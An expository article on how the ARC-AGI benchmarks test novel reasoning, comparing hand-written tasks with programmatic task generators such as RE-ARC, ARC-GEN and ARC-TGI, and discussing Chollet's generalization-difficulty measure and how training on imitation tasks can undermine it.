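# Hand-written tasks and task generators in the ARC-AGI benchmarks

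## What ARC-AGI tests and what makes a task new

ARC-AGI, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence, is a series of tests that measure how well an AI system handles unfamiliar problems. In the first two versions, the problems are small visual puzzles on coloured grids. They require no language or factual knowledge, and people can solve them without practice. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published the first version in 2019 with a paper on what intelligence is and how to measure it. The second version followed in 2025, and the third, which replaces the puzzles with small video games, in 2026.

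In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) objected to treating each program that beat people at chess, Go or a video game as a step towards general intelligence. He argued that a developer can give a program skill at any one known game by writing in the necessary knowledge or supplying enough training data. Given unlimited data, even a lookup table that matches each new situation to the nearest one in its memory could master a video game while hardly generalizing at all. Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system turns what it already knows, plus a little experience, into skill at a task it did not know. This requires tasks that nobody has been able to prepare for.

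### How a task works

Each task has one hidden rule. The test-taker sees solved examples of the rule, usually about three, and then one or more new inputs to which the rule also applies. Each example is a pair of grids, an input and its output. Grids range from a single cell to 30 by 30 cells, and each cell has one of ten colours.

Here is an invented task, easier than most real ones. In the first example, the input is a 5-by-5 grid, black except for a blue 2-by-2 square in the top left corner and a single red cell in the bottom right. In the output, the square is red and the single cell is gone. In the second example, the input has a green bar, three cells long, in the bottom row and a single yellow cell in the top right corner. In the output, the bar is yellow and the single cell is gone. The rule is to paint the larger shape in the colour of the smaller one and then erase the smaller one.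 The test input is a 6-by-6 grid with a grey L of four cells near the middle and a single blue cell in the top row. The answer is a 6-by-6 grid with a blue L in the same place and nothing else.

The test-taker gets neither the rule nor the size of the output grid, and must draw the whole grid from scratch. One wrong cell makes the answer wrong. The official data collection, ARC Prize's *Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence v2 (ARC-AGI-2)*, stores the colours as digits from 0 to 9 and allows both people and machines two tries per test input. Chollet originally allowed three, partly because a few examples can leave a rule slightly ambiguous. The invented task is ambiguous in this way, because the colour could come from the smallest shape or always from a single cell. Both readings give the same blue L here, but they would no longer agree if the smaller shape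 had two cells.

ARC-AGI-3 drops the solved examples and uses games, which its makers call environments. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours and makes one move at a time by pressing one of a few keys or clicking on a cell. Each game has several levels, and the player has to work out its rules and goal.

### What a test-taker has to know already

Solving even the invented task requires some knowledge. The solver has to see that touching cells of one colour form an object, that objects can be compared by size, and that the square is still the same square after it turns red. Developmental psychologists, especially Elizabeth Spelke, call such basic notions Core Knowledge. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes them as common to all humans and typically in place before the age of four. ARC-AGI is designed to require no other prior knowledge.

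Chollet's list from 2019 begins with the ideas that objects hold together, persist when partly hidden, and affect one another by contact. It also includes goals (some puzzles are easiest to read as the start and end of a purposeful action). The rest of the list is counting, comparing and simple addition with numbers up to about ten, and elementary geometry such as symmetry, rotation and the difference between inside and outside. The games of ARC-AGI-3 add simple physics, like gravity and bouncing, and objects that behave as if they had goals. Their designers ruled out letters, digits and conventions such as green for "go".

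The restriction is meant to make the test fair. A puzzle in English would favour whoever had read more English, as ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* points out, and the score would then reflect stored knowledge more than reasoning. Chollet conceded that psychologists have not settled what knowledge is innate, and that ARC might not capture it correctly. Since the permitted concepts are few and public, anything new in a task has to come from how its author combined them.

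### Who gets to see the tasks

Chollet and Mike Knoop founded the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, in April 2024. It maintains the tests, publishes scores for commercial AI models and runs a yearly competition on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning contests. Entrants submit code, which runs offline. ARC Prize notes that entries therefore cannot use commercial models such as GPT or Claude, which run on their makers' machines. In 2025, each entry had twelve hours on four graphics processors to work through 240 hidden tasks.

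The Foundation needs hidden tasks for testing commercial models and for its offline competition, and it sorts all its tasks by who might have seen them. Anyone can download the public tasks, study them and train on them. The semi-private tasks are for testing commercial models, so the Foundation has to send them to a company's servers. It requires the company not to keep the data, but ARC Prize acknowledges in its testing policy that some may leak over time, which is why these tasks are called semi-private. The Foundation never sends the fully private tasks to such companies' servers, and it uses them to decide the final ranking of the offline competition.

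Keeping tasks private protects them less the more they are reused. The ARC-AGI-1 competitions used the same 100 fully private tasks from 2020 to 2024, and Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) estimate in *ARC-AGI-2* that entrants received some 10,000 scores on them in that time. Contestants can learn very little from a single score, but from thousands they can learn a fair amount about which methods suit those 100 tasks, even if nobody ever sees one of the tasks.

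ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1* and *ARC-AGI-2* list the sets of the two grid versions, and the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) lists the sets of games.

| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2019 | 2025 | 2026 |
| Format | grid tasks with solved examples | same format, harder tasks | turn-based games without instructions |
| Public | 400 for training, 400 for evaluation | 1,000 for training, 120 for evaluation | 25 |
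| Semi-private | 100 (added in mid-2024) | 120 | 55 |
| Fully private | 100 | 120 | 55 |
| Human testing | two people tried the fully private tasks and scored 97% and 98% | 407 people; each evaluation task had at least two solvers | 486 people, ten per game; each game had at least two who finished it |

The Foundation often sums up the human results by saying that people can solve 100% of the tasks, which is true in the sense that at least one person solved each task. A typical person solves fewer. On ARC-AGI-2's public evaluation tasks, the average score in the Foundation's own sample was 66%. For ARC-AGI-1, the post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* cites an independent study of 1,729 crowd-workers, who averaged 76% on the public training tasks and 64% on the public evaluation tasks. Ten workers were given each evaluation task, and for 99% of these tasks at least one of the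 ten found the solution.

Machines have since passed those averages. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best offline entry in the results of 4 December 2026 solved 91.25% of the fully private ARC-AGI-2 tasks. The Foundation plans an ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027. The meaning of a score depends on how new the tasks were to the system that solved them.

### New examples and new rules

A short program could generate examples of the earlier task with the blue square and the red cell. It would pick a grid size, a larger and a smaller shape, two colours and two positions, draw the input, then apply the rule to get the output. Using only a 2-by-2 square and a single cell on a 5-by-5 grid, it could produce 24,192 different examples (16 places for the square, 21 free cells for the single cell, and 72 ways to colour the pair). With other shapes and larger grids, the supply would be practically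 unlimited.

The exact grids in each of these examples may never have existed before. But a person who understands the rule has nothing more to learn from them, and a neural network trained on twenty thousand of them will probably handle the rest. Chollet uses the term "local generalization" for this ability to handle new cases from a familiar range after dense practice on it. He thought that several benchmarks of the time measured little more. CoinRun and Obstacle Tower, for instance, tested programs on new levels of a game they had already practiced. But the developers had the generator that made the levels, so they could produce as many training levels as they liked.

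Another task could keep the same shapes but change the rule. The larger shape might slide across the grid until it touches the smaller one, or the output might contain as many copies of the small shape as the large one has cells. Practice at recolouring helps a solver pick out the objects but helps little with finding the new rule, which the solver has to work out from two or three examples. Chollet designed ARC-AGI to create this situation repeatedly, with a different rule each time.

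No one disputes that programs can supply new examples, but people disagree about whether a program that makes new rules does more than rearrange what its author put in. In 2019, Chollet doubted that it does, at least for any fixed program, and had people write most of the tasks by hand.

The boundary between the two senses is not perfectly sharp. Suppose that in one task the largest of three shapes takes its colour from the smallest, and in another it takes its colour from the middle one. The second rule could count as new or as a variation on the first. The reviewers who selected tasks for ARC-AGI-2 treated two tasks as redundant if a single program would probably solve both. That is a sensible working test, but the result depends on how flexible the program can be, since a program with a setting for which shape gives the colour would solve both tasks. Newness of rules seems to come in degrees,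 and a task can differ from every published task while still being quite similar to some of them.

### New to whom?

A task can also be new to a program but familiar to the program's developer. Suppose a developer solves the recolouring task and writes the rule into the code. The program will then get the test input right although it has never processed such a grid, but the developer will have done the reasoning. Chollet took this to be the lesson of earlier attempts to give intelligence tests to machines, going back to ANALOGY, a 1960s program that solved geometric puzzles of the sort found in such tests. T. G. Evans, who wrote ANALOGY, knew what the puzzles were like and built the method for solving them into the program.

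Chollet distinguishes between system-centric generalization, where a system handles situations it has not encountered, and developer-aware generalization, where neither the system nor its developer has encountered them. Machine learning researchers ordinarily measure system-centric generalization by holding back part of a dataset for testing. ARC-AGI is designed to measure developer-aware generalization, which is a stricter standard, and it uses private tasks so that developers cannot work out the solutions in advance.

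It is unclear how much novelty hiding the tasks ensures. Developers have not seen the hidden tasks, but they know the format and the list of Core Knowledge, and they can learn from well over a thousand public tasks. Chollet admitted in 2019 that he had no measure of how much the evaluation tasks differed from the training tasks, and that with only 1,000 tasks there might be enough overlap for some unintelligent shortcut to work. He hoped that public competitions would reveal such shortcuts.

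Modern models make it much easier to take the shortcut of training on imitations of a benchmark's tasks. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer can ask a model to write more tasks in the same format and solve them, check the solutions automatically, train the model on the reasoning that worked, and repeat the cycle until it has practised on millions of imitations. This can help even if no hidden task leaks. If the imitations cover the range of possible rules densely enough, a hidden task will tend to closely resemble one of them, and solving it starts to look like local generalization.

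For official ARC-AGI-3 scores, the Foundation wants systems that have had no special preparation for the games, so that the kind of problem is new to them and not just the individual game. The Foundation can keep its own games secret, but it has no such control over what AI companies put into their training data, and a company may well train on similar puzzles without having the test in mind.

Where the tasks come from therefore matters a great deal. People can write them one at a time, which takes work, or programs can generate them in bulk. Which method keeps tasks new to a system whose builders know the format and can train on imitations?

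## Why the tasks are written by hand

In 2019, Chollet had people write most of the ARC tasks, whereas an earlier test, José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test, used a program to generate its problems. In a list comparing ARC with ordinary intelligence tests, Chollet wrote that its tasks are "in majority not programmatically generated", and he considered it a weakness for a test to rely on one static "master" program. Such a program is presumably simple, since the test's designer had to write it. A developer could work out how it operates and then solve every task it can make, so a high score would no longer require any adapting. Later in the paper, Chollet added that a static program limits how varied and complex the tasks can become.

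The claim applies only to unchanging programs that make up new rules. "In majority" allows for the possibility that some tasks in ARC-AGI-1 were generated, though Chollet gave no number. The same paper later proposes a test built around a generator that keeps learning.

Chollet put the point more strongly on the Lex Fridman Podcast in August 2020, saying that an algorithm that could generate every possible ARC task along with its solution would completely invalidate the test. In June 2024, he discussed an easier attack on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He said that a model trained on millions or billions of ARC-like puzzles relies on some overlap between those puzzles and the test, and that this is still memorization. A developer who takes this approach doesn't need to decode the test-maker's program, because any generator that covers the same kinds of tasks will work.

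*ConceptARC at Scale* (2026) describes a generator of roughly the kind Chollet warned about. Its domain-specific language (DSL), a small programming language for grid tasks, specifies each task by a layout, a selector and an action. Judging by their names, these determine how the shapes are arranged, which shapes the rule applies to and what happens to them. The recolouring task with the blue square would fit this scheme. The researchers generated 1,600 tasks, 100 for each concept tested, and reviewed every one by hand. The review removes ambiguous and inconsistent tasks, but a developer who knew all the layouts, selectors and actions would still know in outline every rule the test could contain. This matters less for a study of whether models grasp particular concepts than for a test of novelty.

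### How Chollet measures what is new

Chollet turned his definition of intelligence, efficiency in acquiring skill over a range of tasks, into a formula. Schematically, each task contributes

skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

and the measure is the average over all tasks in the range, with more weight on the tasks that people value more. Priors are whatever the system already contains that bears on the solution. Experience is the relevant new information it receives in training. A developer who has the task generator can build its components into the system, which raises the priors, or train the system on its output, which raises the experience. Skill goes up either way, but so does the number it is divided by.

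Generalization difficulty is the part of the formula that stands for novelty. Chollet builds it from algorithmic complexity, also called Kolmogorov complexity. The complexity of a string s, written H(s), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs s in some fixed programming language. H(s | t) is the length of the shortest program that outputs s when it gets t for free. For a task T, training material C and a required level of skill θ, the generalization difficulty is

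GD = H(Sol | TrainSol) / H(Sol)

Sol is the shortest program that performs T at level θ or better in the test. TrainSol is the shortest program that does as well as possible on C. The top of the fraction is therefore the number of bits someone must add to the training solution to get one that passes the test, and the bottom is the number needed when starting from nothing. At 0, the training solution already passes. Near 1, it is almost no help. (Chollet's wording has the fraction as the part of the solution that the training solution explains, but the formula gives the part it leaves unexplained.)

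Chollet illustrates the idea with points on a line that a program must label true or false. In training, −0.75 is false and 0.15 is true. One of the shortest rules that fits is "true if above zero", but it fails on the test point, −0.1, whose correct label is true. A program that stores both training points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right, although it is longer. Chollet concludes that a system needs more than the simplest rule that fits what it has already seen.

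A second version of the formula covers developer-aware generalization, where the task has to be new to the developers too. This version is H(Sol | TrainSol, IS) / H(Sol), where IS is the system before training, including everything its developers built into it. If they built in the solution, the fraction falls to about zero, no matter how unfamiliar the task is to other people.

### How much a generator can add

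Chollet did not quantify his worry about generators, but the developer-aware formula makes it possible to do so. If the developers have built the test's own generator into their system, the quantity to calculate is the number of further bits needed to pick out one task.

If the generator chooses among 1,024 equally likely tasks, ten binary digits are enough to identify any of them, because log2(1,024) is 10. Tasks that are not equally likely can be pictured end to end along a line of length 1, with each taking up a stretch as long as its probability p. Starting with the whole line, each binary digit selects the left or right half of what remains. After log2(1/p) digits, the remaining piece is about as long as the task's stretch, and one or two more digits place it entirely inside. So anyone who knows the generator can describe a task of probability p in about log2(1/p) bits. The generator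 has to apply the rule to draw the output grids, so this description also provides a program that solves the task. The numerator of Chollet's fraction therefore can't be much larger than log2(1/p) plus a fixed amount for the decoding program.

If a generator makes each rule by chaining three building blocks from a set of 160, such as "rotate the grid" or "keep only the largest object", it can produce 160 × 160 × 160 = 4,096,000 programs. If all are equally likely, about 22 bits identify any one of them. If the shortest solution to one of these tasks would take 2,000 bits (250 characters of code) without the building blocks, the generalization difficulty for a developer who has them is at most 22/2,000, or about 1%, ignoring the decoding program.

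A computer can find those 22 bits without insight by running all four million programs on the solved examples and keeping those that reproduce every output exactly. This takes about seven minutes at 10,000 programs a second. The winning entry in the first ARC competition, held on Kaggle in 2020 with 913 teams, worked similarly. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, it searched by brute force through combinations of hand-made operations and solved about 20% of the hidden tasks, and this remained the dominant approach for the next three years. ARC Prize holds that brute-force search demonstrates skill, not intelligence, and it limits contestants' guesses and computing time.

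Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, objects that H, and therefore the fraction, depends on the programming language. Changing the language shifts H by no more than a constant, but the constant can be enormous and does not cancel out of a ratio. In Gurevich's example, a task has 1 bit in the numerator and 100 in the denominator, so its generalization difficulty is 1/100. In a language that adds a million bits to both, the fraction becomes 1,000,001/1,000,100, which is practically 1, so the same task goes from almost nothing new to almost everything new. Gurevich grants that one could, in principle, agree on a single language with as little as possible built in. But no program can compute H, or even stay within a fixed distance of it, so he thinks the theory serves Chollet better as inspiration than as a foundation.

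This weakens the 1% figure more than the 22-bit figure. We can tell that 22 bits single out one program among four million without computing H, and the number of candidates is the same in any language. An upper limit of this kind is enough for the argument against generators.

### Easy to describe, hard to find

With chains of ten blocks, the same generator can make about 1.1 × 10²² programs, so identifying one takes about 73 bits. Trying them all at a billion programs a second would take roughly 350,000 years. Many chains would do the same thing (four quarter-turns, for example, do nothing), but probably not enough of them to make exhaustive search practical. The developer is like someone who knows how a password generator works but still has to guess a random eleven-character password, which contains about as many bits. So Chollet's claim that reverse-engineering the master program would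 be enough to solve every task is too strong, since it holds for generators that make short chains but can fail for those that make long ones.

*ARC-GEN* (2025) offers some practical evidence that making tasks is easier than solving them. It presents programs that make new examples of existing ARC tasks, and reports that for most tasks the generator was much easier to code than the solution. The programmer can start with the finished output and hide parts of it to get the input. For example, blotting out a corner of a symmetrical pattern takes a line or two of code, while the solver has to discover the symmetry to fill the corner back in.

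Chollet could reply that a hard task need not be a new one. Chess is very hard despite its short rules, but he argued that building a chess champion had taught researchers little beyond how to play chess and similar board games. Finding ten-block chains might likewise be a demanding but fixed skill. Developers could practise it as much as they liked, since the generator gives them every task together with the chain that solves it. They could train a neural network to guess from the grids which blocks are likely, then search only the promising chains. Unlike a half-right password guess, which reveals nothing, a half-right chain may well produce the right shapes in the wrong colours, and a search can build on that. Only experiments can show how well this works at depth ten, since it depends on the blocks.

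ARC tasks also have to be solvable by ordinary people from about three examples, and most random chains of ten operations would presumably look like noise to them. If the test-maker discards those chains, many of the remaining tasks may have shorter descriptions that a search could find. This is a guess, and a step that seems simple to a person doesn't necessarily match any of the 160 blocks.

Chollet's 2019 argument assumed that a task generator would be simple because a person had to write it down. That assumption is out of date, because a test-maker can now ask a language model to invent tasks, and nobody wrote down everything the model has learned. No one could list all the tasks it might produce. But the attack Chollet described in 2024 still works, because a developer can use the same model, or a similar one, to generate a million training tasks.

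### People are generators too

The limit of log2(1/p) bits also applies to human authors. Chollet wrote most of the thousand tasks in ARC-AGI-1 himself, and he has habits and favourite tricks like anyone else. Someone who knew them perfectly could assign a probability p to each possible next task and describe the one he wrote in about log2(1/p) bits.

Chollet has conceded much of this. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that a test needs a real source of novelty and that a human is "not a very good source" of it. He had to pace himself, because a person can invent only so many unique tasks in a day. He admitted that some of the tasks were redundant, and hoped that crowdsourcing would make the collection more diverse and free of some of his personal biases. He also described ARC as a recombination of a very small set of assumptions, a description that would fit a task generator fairly well.

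He also said that the Kaggle contestants were exploiting a flaw in ARC by anticipating what sorts of tasks the hidden set might contain. This suggests reading the winner's 20% as a minimum estimate of how many hidden tasks were predictable. The contestants had not seen those tasks, but the winner's search solved about a fifth of them using operations prepared in advance. Someone with a better library of operations or a faster computer might have solved more in the same way.

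Nobody has measured the size of an author's repertoire. That would require estimating how many bits it takes to describe a hidden task to someone who has studied all the public ones. Any estimate would be an upper limit, because a better model of the author could always lower it. The designers of ARC-AGI-3 use a related but rougher measure when they ask whether one short program could solve two of their games.

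The best argument for human authors is that developers can't copy them. Developers can read a program's code or run it a billion times, but they have to infer Chollet's habits from the tasks he has published. People also take ideas from outside any list of operations. Someone who has watched water run around a stone can turn that into a grid task, even if no DSL has an operation for it. And if one author runs out of ideas, the test-maker can bring in others.

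Writing tasks by hand protects the hidden ones only to the extent that they differ from what the public tasks would suggest. Models can still practise densely on imitations of the public tasks, which is the danger that *ARC-AGI-3* describes, and the protection weakens as models get better at producing those imitations.

### What Chollet conceded, and his alternative

In 2019, Chollet listed five weaknesses of ARC, including the three already mentioned: the unmeasured novelty of the evaluation tasks, the possible overlap between tasks, and the doubts about Core Knowledge. To measure novelty, he planned to estimate each task's generalization difficulty from people's success rates. Once programs that solve ARC made it possible to approximate his formula, he would compare those approximations with the estimates. A lack of correlation would have counted against the formula. He also intended to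 keep adding new tasks to make shortcuts through overlapping tasks less likely.

Another weakness is that nobody had shown the test to be valid, in the sense that a good score predicts success at anything else. Chollet thought that showing this would take large studies of people, and later of AI systems that could solve ARC.

Chollet's remaining complaint was that the test format is too closed and the scoring all or nothing. He would have preferred to let the test-taker ask an example generator for new inputs, propose answers and get feedback until its answers were reliably correct. The score would be the amount of feedback it needed. He was therefore willing to have a program make new examples inside the test, where it can control how much practice everyone gets, but he tried to design tasks that would be hard to generate new data from outside the test. He had limited success, since *Addressing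 the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus via Procedural Example Generation* (Hodel, 2024) supplied an example generator for each of the 400 public training tasks.

Later versions addressed part of the list. For ARC-AGI-2, Chollet and colleagues cut down on tasks that near-trivial methods could solve, so that scores would distinguish systems across a wider range. ARC-AGI-3 made the test interactive, and its score depends on how many actions a player needs.

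Chollet acknowledged that writing tasks by hand is slow, makes generalization difficulty hard to control, and may yield tasks that are too alike. He also acknowledged that it does not scale well, although a benchmark of this type needs a constant supply of substantially new tasks. As a solution, he proposed a task generator in which a "teacher" program would invent tasks for "student" programs and learn from the results, aiming for tasks that are new and challenging to a given student but still solvable. The teacher would have to adapt its tasks as the students improved. Chollet compared the idea to POET, an existing system, and to an earlier proposal for an "anytime intelligence test".

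The limit on generators would still apply to a teacher that learns, because the teacher, the students and their learning rules together make up one larger program, which is fixed apart from its random numbers. A developer with a copy could run it and practise on the tasks it produced. Chollet also required the teacher to draw on an outside source such as the real world, which he assumed to contain complexity that no one can compress. A copy of the program would then not be enough, because the developer would also need to know what the teacher was going to take from the world.

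The proposal has its own problems, and Chollet did not say how to prevent them. If the teacher fits its tasks to each student, two systems no longer take the same test, although he wanted standardized tests that allow fair comparisons. Real-world material could also bring in knowledge beyond Core Knowledge that only some test-takers would have.

The Foundation still has people write its tasks. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes each game as "handcrafted by a team of human game designers". The team built tools to speed up production and tested the games automatically, but *ARC-AGI-3* reports that thinking of new games was often harder than programming them.

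## RE-ARC: programs that make new examples of old tasks

In April 2024, Michael Hodel of the Institute of Neuroinformatics in Zurich released RE-ARC, a set of 400 programs that generate new examples of the public training tasks in ARC-AGI-1. Hodel thought that after more than four years of attempts on ARC, researchers still hadn't done basic experiments. One such experiment would measure how well different neural networks learn a single task from a fixed number of examples, but ARC provides only about three examples per task, which is too few.

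### From a rule to a generator

For each task, Hodel worked out the rule from the original examples and then wrote a short Python program that makes new ones. Rotating or recolouring the existing grids adds little variety and can break the rule, though it would have been less work. If the blocks in a task always fall to the bottom edge, turning an example on its side makes them fall to the left.

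Each generator builds its examples from scratch. It picks random values for whatever the rule leaves open, such as the height and width of the grid or the number of objects. To make an object, it typically picks a size and adds neighbouring cells until the object is that big. Then it tries random positions until the object covers nothing it shouldn't. The generator often draws the input and output together, and if a rule is easier to apply in reverse, it starts with the output and derives the input. The median generator has 40 lines of code and calls the random number functions ten times.

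Hodel deliberately let the generated examples vary more widely than the originals. For example, if all the original grids of a task are 10 by 10 but the rule would work at any size, the generator varies the size. The generators stay within ARC's limits on colours and grid size. Every generator can make at least 10,000 different examples, and most can make far more. Hodel wanted most people to be able to solve any generated example within three guesses after seeing only the originals, but did not report testing this with people.

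A bug in a generator could spoil thousands of examples, too many to check by hand, so Hodel also wrote a verifier for each task. The verifier is a program that receives only the input grid and applies the task's rule to compute the output. RE-ARC keeps an example only if the generator and verifier agree on the output. For the median task, this yields about 1,000 different verified examples per second. The released dataset contains 1,000 examples for each task, or 400,000 in all.

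The verifiers use a DSL that Hodel had published in 2023. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) describes the DSL's 160 basic functions, which include ones that find or recolour objects, rotate or fill grids, measure heights and distances, select items such as the most common colour, and combine functions into new ones. *Domain Specific Language for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC-DSL-LLM)*, an adaptation for language models, says the original was meant to be a small set of functions, each useful for many tasks, that could together express a solution to any ARC task.

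A program in this DSL is a list of steps, each of which stores one result for later steps to use. For the invented task with the blue square and the red cell, the program would list the objects, pick out the largest and the smallest, read the colour of the smallest, paint the largest in that colour and erase the smallest. The median verifier calls 18 basic functions, far too many for a search that tries every combination.

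To test the verifiers, Hodel ran them on the original examples. They got every example right in 389 of the 400 tasks. In five of the others, the originals contained errors or Hodel had slightly changed the rule, and in the remaining six the verifier failed on one original example each. This test catches most coding errors, but it can't catch every misreading of a rule, because Hodel wrote both the generator and the verifier from one interpretation of the task, and several interpretations may fit the three or four original examples.

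### A task with 27 examples

Task a85d4709 in the public training set shows how this can go wrong. Each input is a 3-by-3 grid with one grey cell in every row. In the output, each row is a single colour, set by the grey cell's column.

There are only 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 such inputs, so Hodel had to widen the task to reach 10,000 examples. According to *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026), the generator varies the width of the grids and divides each row into three regions, and the region that contains the odd cell determines the row's colour.

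Suppose a row has nine cells, divided into three equally wide regions, and the odd cell is second. That cell lies in the left region, so the row gets the colour for "left". But someone who has seen only 3-by-3 grids could just as reasonably conclude that the first cell means "left", the last means "right" and everything in between means "middle". This reading also fits every original example, and it gives the row the colour for "middle". The verifier can't flag the problem because it applies the same reading as the generator. Beger and colleagues conclude that the widened rule is consistent with the original examples, but that a solver would have little reason to infer it from them.

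They also found signs that the problem is common. They showed five AI models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, only the original examples of each training task and asked them to write a program for its rule. When they tested these programs on RE-ARC's examples, accuracy dropped to roughly 3%. A program has to work on many samples of a task, so a few unusual ones may be enough to make it fail. The result therefore probably doesn't mean that 97% of RE-ARC's examples depart from the original rule.

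How much this matters depends on what the examples are for. A network that trains on thousands of wide grids can learn where the regions begin and end, but a solver who gets only the original 3-by-3 grids has to guess where they are in a test input nine cells wide. Hodel acknowledged that the true rule of a task is not well defined, and defined the widened task as whatever the generator produces and the verifier accepts.

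### Setting and measuring difficulty

Each generator accepts two numbers between 0 and 1 that narrow the range from which it draws sizes and counts. If a grid can be 1 to 30 cells high, setting the numbers to 1/3 and 1 gives heights of 10 to 30. If there can be two to five objects, setting them to 0 and 1/2 gives two or three. Hodel suggests making an easy set with the lower half of the range and a hard set with the upper half. Finer divisions can fail, partly because the quantities depend on each other. For example, a small grid has no room for many objects, even at a high setting.

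RE-ARC also scores the difficulty of finished examples in two ways. The first score, RNG-difficulty, is the average of the random numbers that the generator drew within the chosen limits. Hodel calls it heavily flawed, since the number of objects counts for no more than the number of cells in one of them. The second, PSO-difficulty, is

(P/1800 + S/10 + O/P) / 3

P is the number of cells, S the number of colours, and O the number of objects, where any connected area of one colour counts as an object. Two full-size grids have 1,800 cells, so P presumably covers the input and output together. The first example of the recolouring task has 50 cells, three colours including black, and five objects (three in the input and two in the output), so its score is (0.028 + 0.3 + 0.1)/3, or about 0.14. If the same two shapes were on 30-by-30 grids, the score would triple to about 0.43, although the only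 change would be more black background, which would hardly make the task harder for a person.

Hodel offered both scores mainly as inspiration and advised researchers to design measures for their own questions. Neither takes novelty into account.

### Staying closer to the originals

Michael Moffitt of Google wrote ARC-GEN, a second set of generators for the same 400 tasks, with the opposite aim. According to *ARC-GEN*, the generated examples should stay within the limits of the originals and resemble them statistically.

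In task 543a7ed5, the input shows three pink rectangles, some of them hollow, on a cyan grid of 15 by 15 cells. The output adds a green border around each rectangle and fills the holes with yellow. RE-ARC varies the number of rectangles, their colours and the size of the grid, although the original examples do not show whether a rectangle in another colour would also get a green border. ARC-GEN keeps the three pink rectangles and the grid size, and varies only the rectangles' positions, sides and holes. The holes must cover at least six cells in total, the smallest total in the original examples. Users can request more variety, such as eight rectangles on a 28-by-28 grid.

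A generator can also be too narrow. One that never made hollow rectangles would have been easier to write, but a program that ignored holes would then pass every test. To guard against this, Moffitt worked out by hand the settings that make each generator reproduce the original examples exactly, and all 400 generators do so. This shows that each generator can produce the originals, but not that its random examples look much like them.

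For a second check, Moffitt used solution programs that other people had written. RE-ARC's verifiers solved ARC-GEN's examples for all 400 tasks. So did the programs of BARC, a synthetic-data project, for the 108 tasks it covers. On RE-ARC's examples, only 4 of the 108 BARC programs succeeded, or 3.7%, which is close to what Beger and colleagues found with programs written by AI models. (BARC's own examples did poorly too. RE-ARC's verifiers handled them for 65 tasks, which is 16.25% of the 400 but 60% of those that BARC covers.)

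Hodel reported that six of RE-ARC's verifiers each fail on one original example, yet the same verifiers solve every example ARC-GEN produced for those tasks. Unless Hodel has since corrected the verifiers, ARC-GEN's random draws seem to miss whatever makes those six examples unusual.

Moffitt wanted close copies for the 2025 Google Code Golf Championship, where contestants had to write the shortest possible program for each of the 400 tasks. Contestants could have passed a test on only the original examples by storing the answers, so the organizers checked the programs on 100,000 examples from ARC-GEN. If those examples had followed wider rules, programs that solved the original task correctly would have failed. In March 2026, Moffitt extended the *ARC-GEN* repository to 500 more tasks, from ARC-AGI-2.

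*ARC-TGI* (Lehmann, Khushbakht and colleagues, 2026) covers fewer of the official tasks than RE-ARC. Of its 461 generators, 215 are for ARC-AGI-1, 66 are for ARC-AGI-2, and the rest are for Mini-ARC, a simplified collection on 5-by-5 grids. But it addresses a problem that RE-ARC leaves open. RE-ARC draws each example independently, so a handful of examples may not show enough to work out the rule. In the task with the grey cells, three random examples in the original format have nine rows in total. In about 8% of cases, one of the three positions never occurs in those rows, so the solver cannot know its colour. ARC-TGI generates all the examples of a task together and discards sets with such gaps. One of its tasks has different rules for 3-by-3 and 5-by-5 objects, so the generator makes sure both sizes appear among the solved examples.

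ARC-TGI can also vary details that stay the same throughout the original task. In one original task, coloured bars stack at the bottom of the grid, aligned to the right. The generator also makes tasks in which they stack at the top or align to the left. The reviewers of ARC-AGI-2 would probably have treated these variants as redundant.

The evidence that ARC-TGI is faithful to the original tasks is weaker than the evidence for ARC-GEN. The automatic check reruns the program that made the outputs, so it detects faulty files but not cases where someone misread the original task's rule. Lehmann and colleagues also compared the distribution of grid sizes with that of the originals, and people inspected samples and corrected the generators over 14 months. Difficulty also carries over, which is indirect evidence of faithfulness. The language model Qwen3-30B solved no tasks from 52 of the 200 generators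 tested, and it also failed the original task for 49 of those 52. The team left formal tests of whether people can solve the generated tasks for later.

### Practising a known rule

RE-ARC came without experimental results, but Ingram and Merritt (2025) ran the experiment Hodel had proposed in *A Neural Affinity Framework for Abstract Reasoning*. They used a very small transformer (the type of network behind most language models) with 1.7 million parameters. For each of 302 tasks, they trained a separate copy on 400 examples and tested it on new examples of the same task. On 210 of the tasks, the network got more than 80% of the cells right but fewer than 10% of the grids completely right.

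Ingram and Merritt conclude that transformers learn local patterns but are badly suited to assembling them into a correct whole. That seems too strong. In many ARC tasks, most of the output is background or an unchanged copy of the input, so getting 80% of the cells right can be a poor result, and 400 examples may be too few. They also reanalysed ViTARC, an earlier project that trained one model per task on up to a million examples. On average, those models solved 78% of new examples on the tasks that Ingram and Merritt thought best suited to transformers, and 52% on the least suited. So a million examples of one rule are usually enough for a network to learn much of it, though one task stayed at 0%.

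Controlling the difficulty allows a stricter test, in which the rule stays the same but the new examples fall outside the range used in training. *Channel-Wise MLPs Improve the Generalization of Recurrent Convolutional Networks* (2025) uses RE-ARC this way, training networks on nearly 33,000 examples per task with difficulty settings between 0.3 and 0.5 and testing them on harder ones. Nishat, Lehmann and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with 123 ARC-TGI generators in *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks*. After training on grids of up to 15 by 15 cells, the small language model Qwen3-1.7B solved 68.5% of new tasks on grids of that size but only 24.3% on larger grids. When it was trained on large grids instead, its score dropped less, from 65% on large grids to 51.4% on small ones.

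A person who understood a rule would have little trouble applying it to a bigger grid. Part of the drop may come from input length, since the model receives grids as text and larger grids take more text. Even so, three handmade examples on similar grids could not have revealed the weakness.

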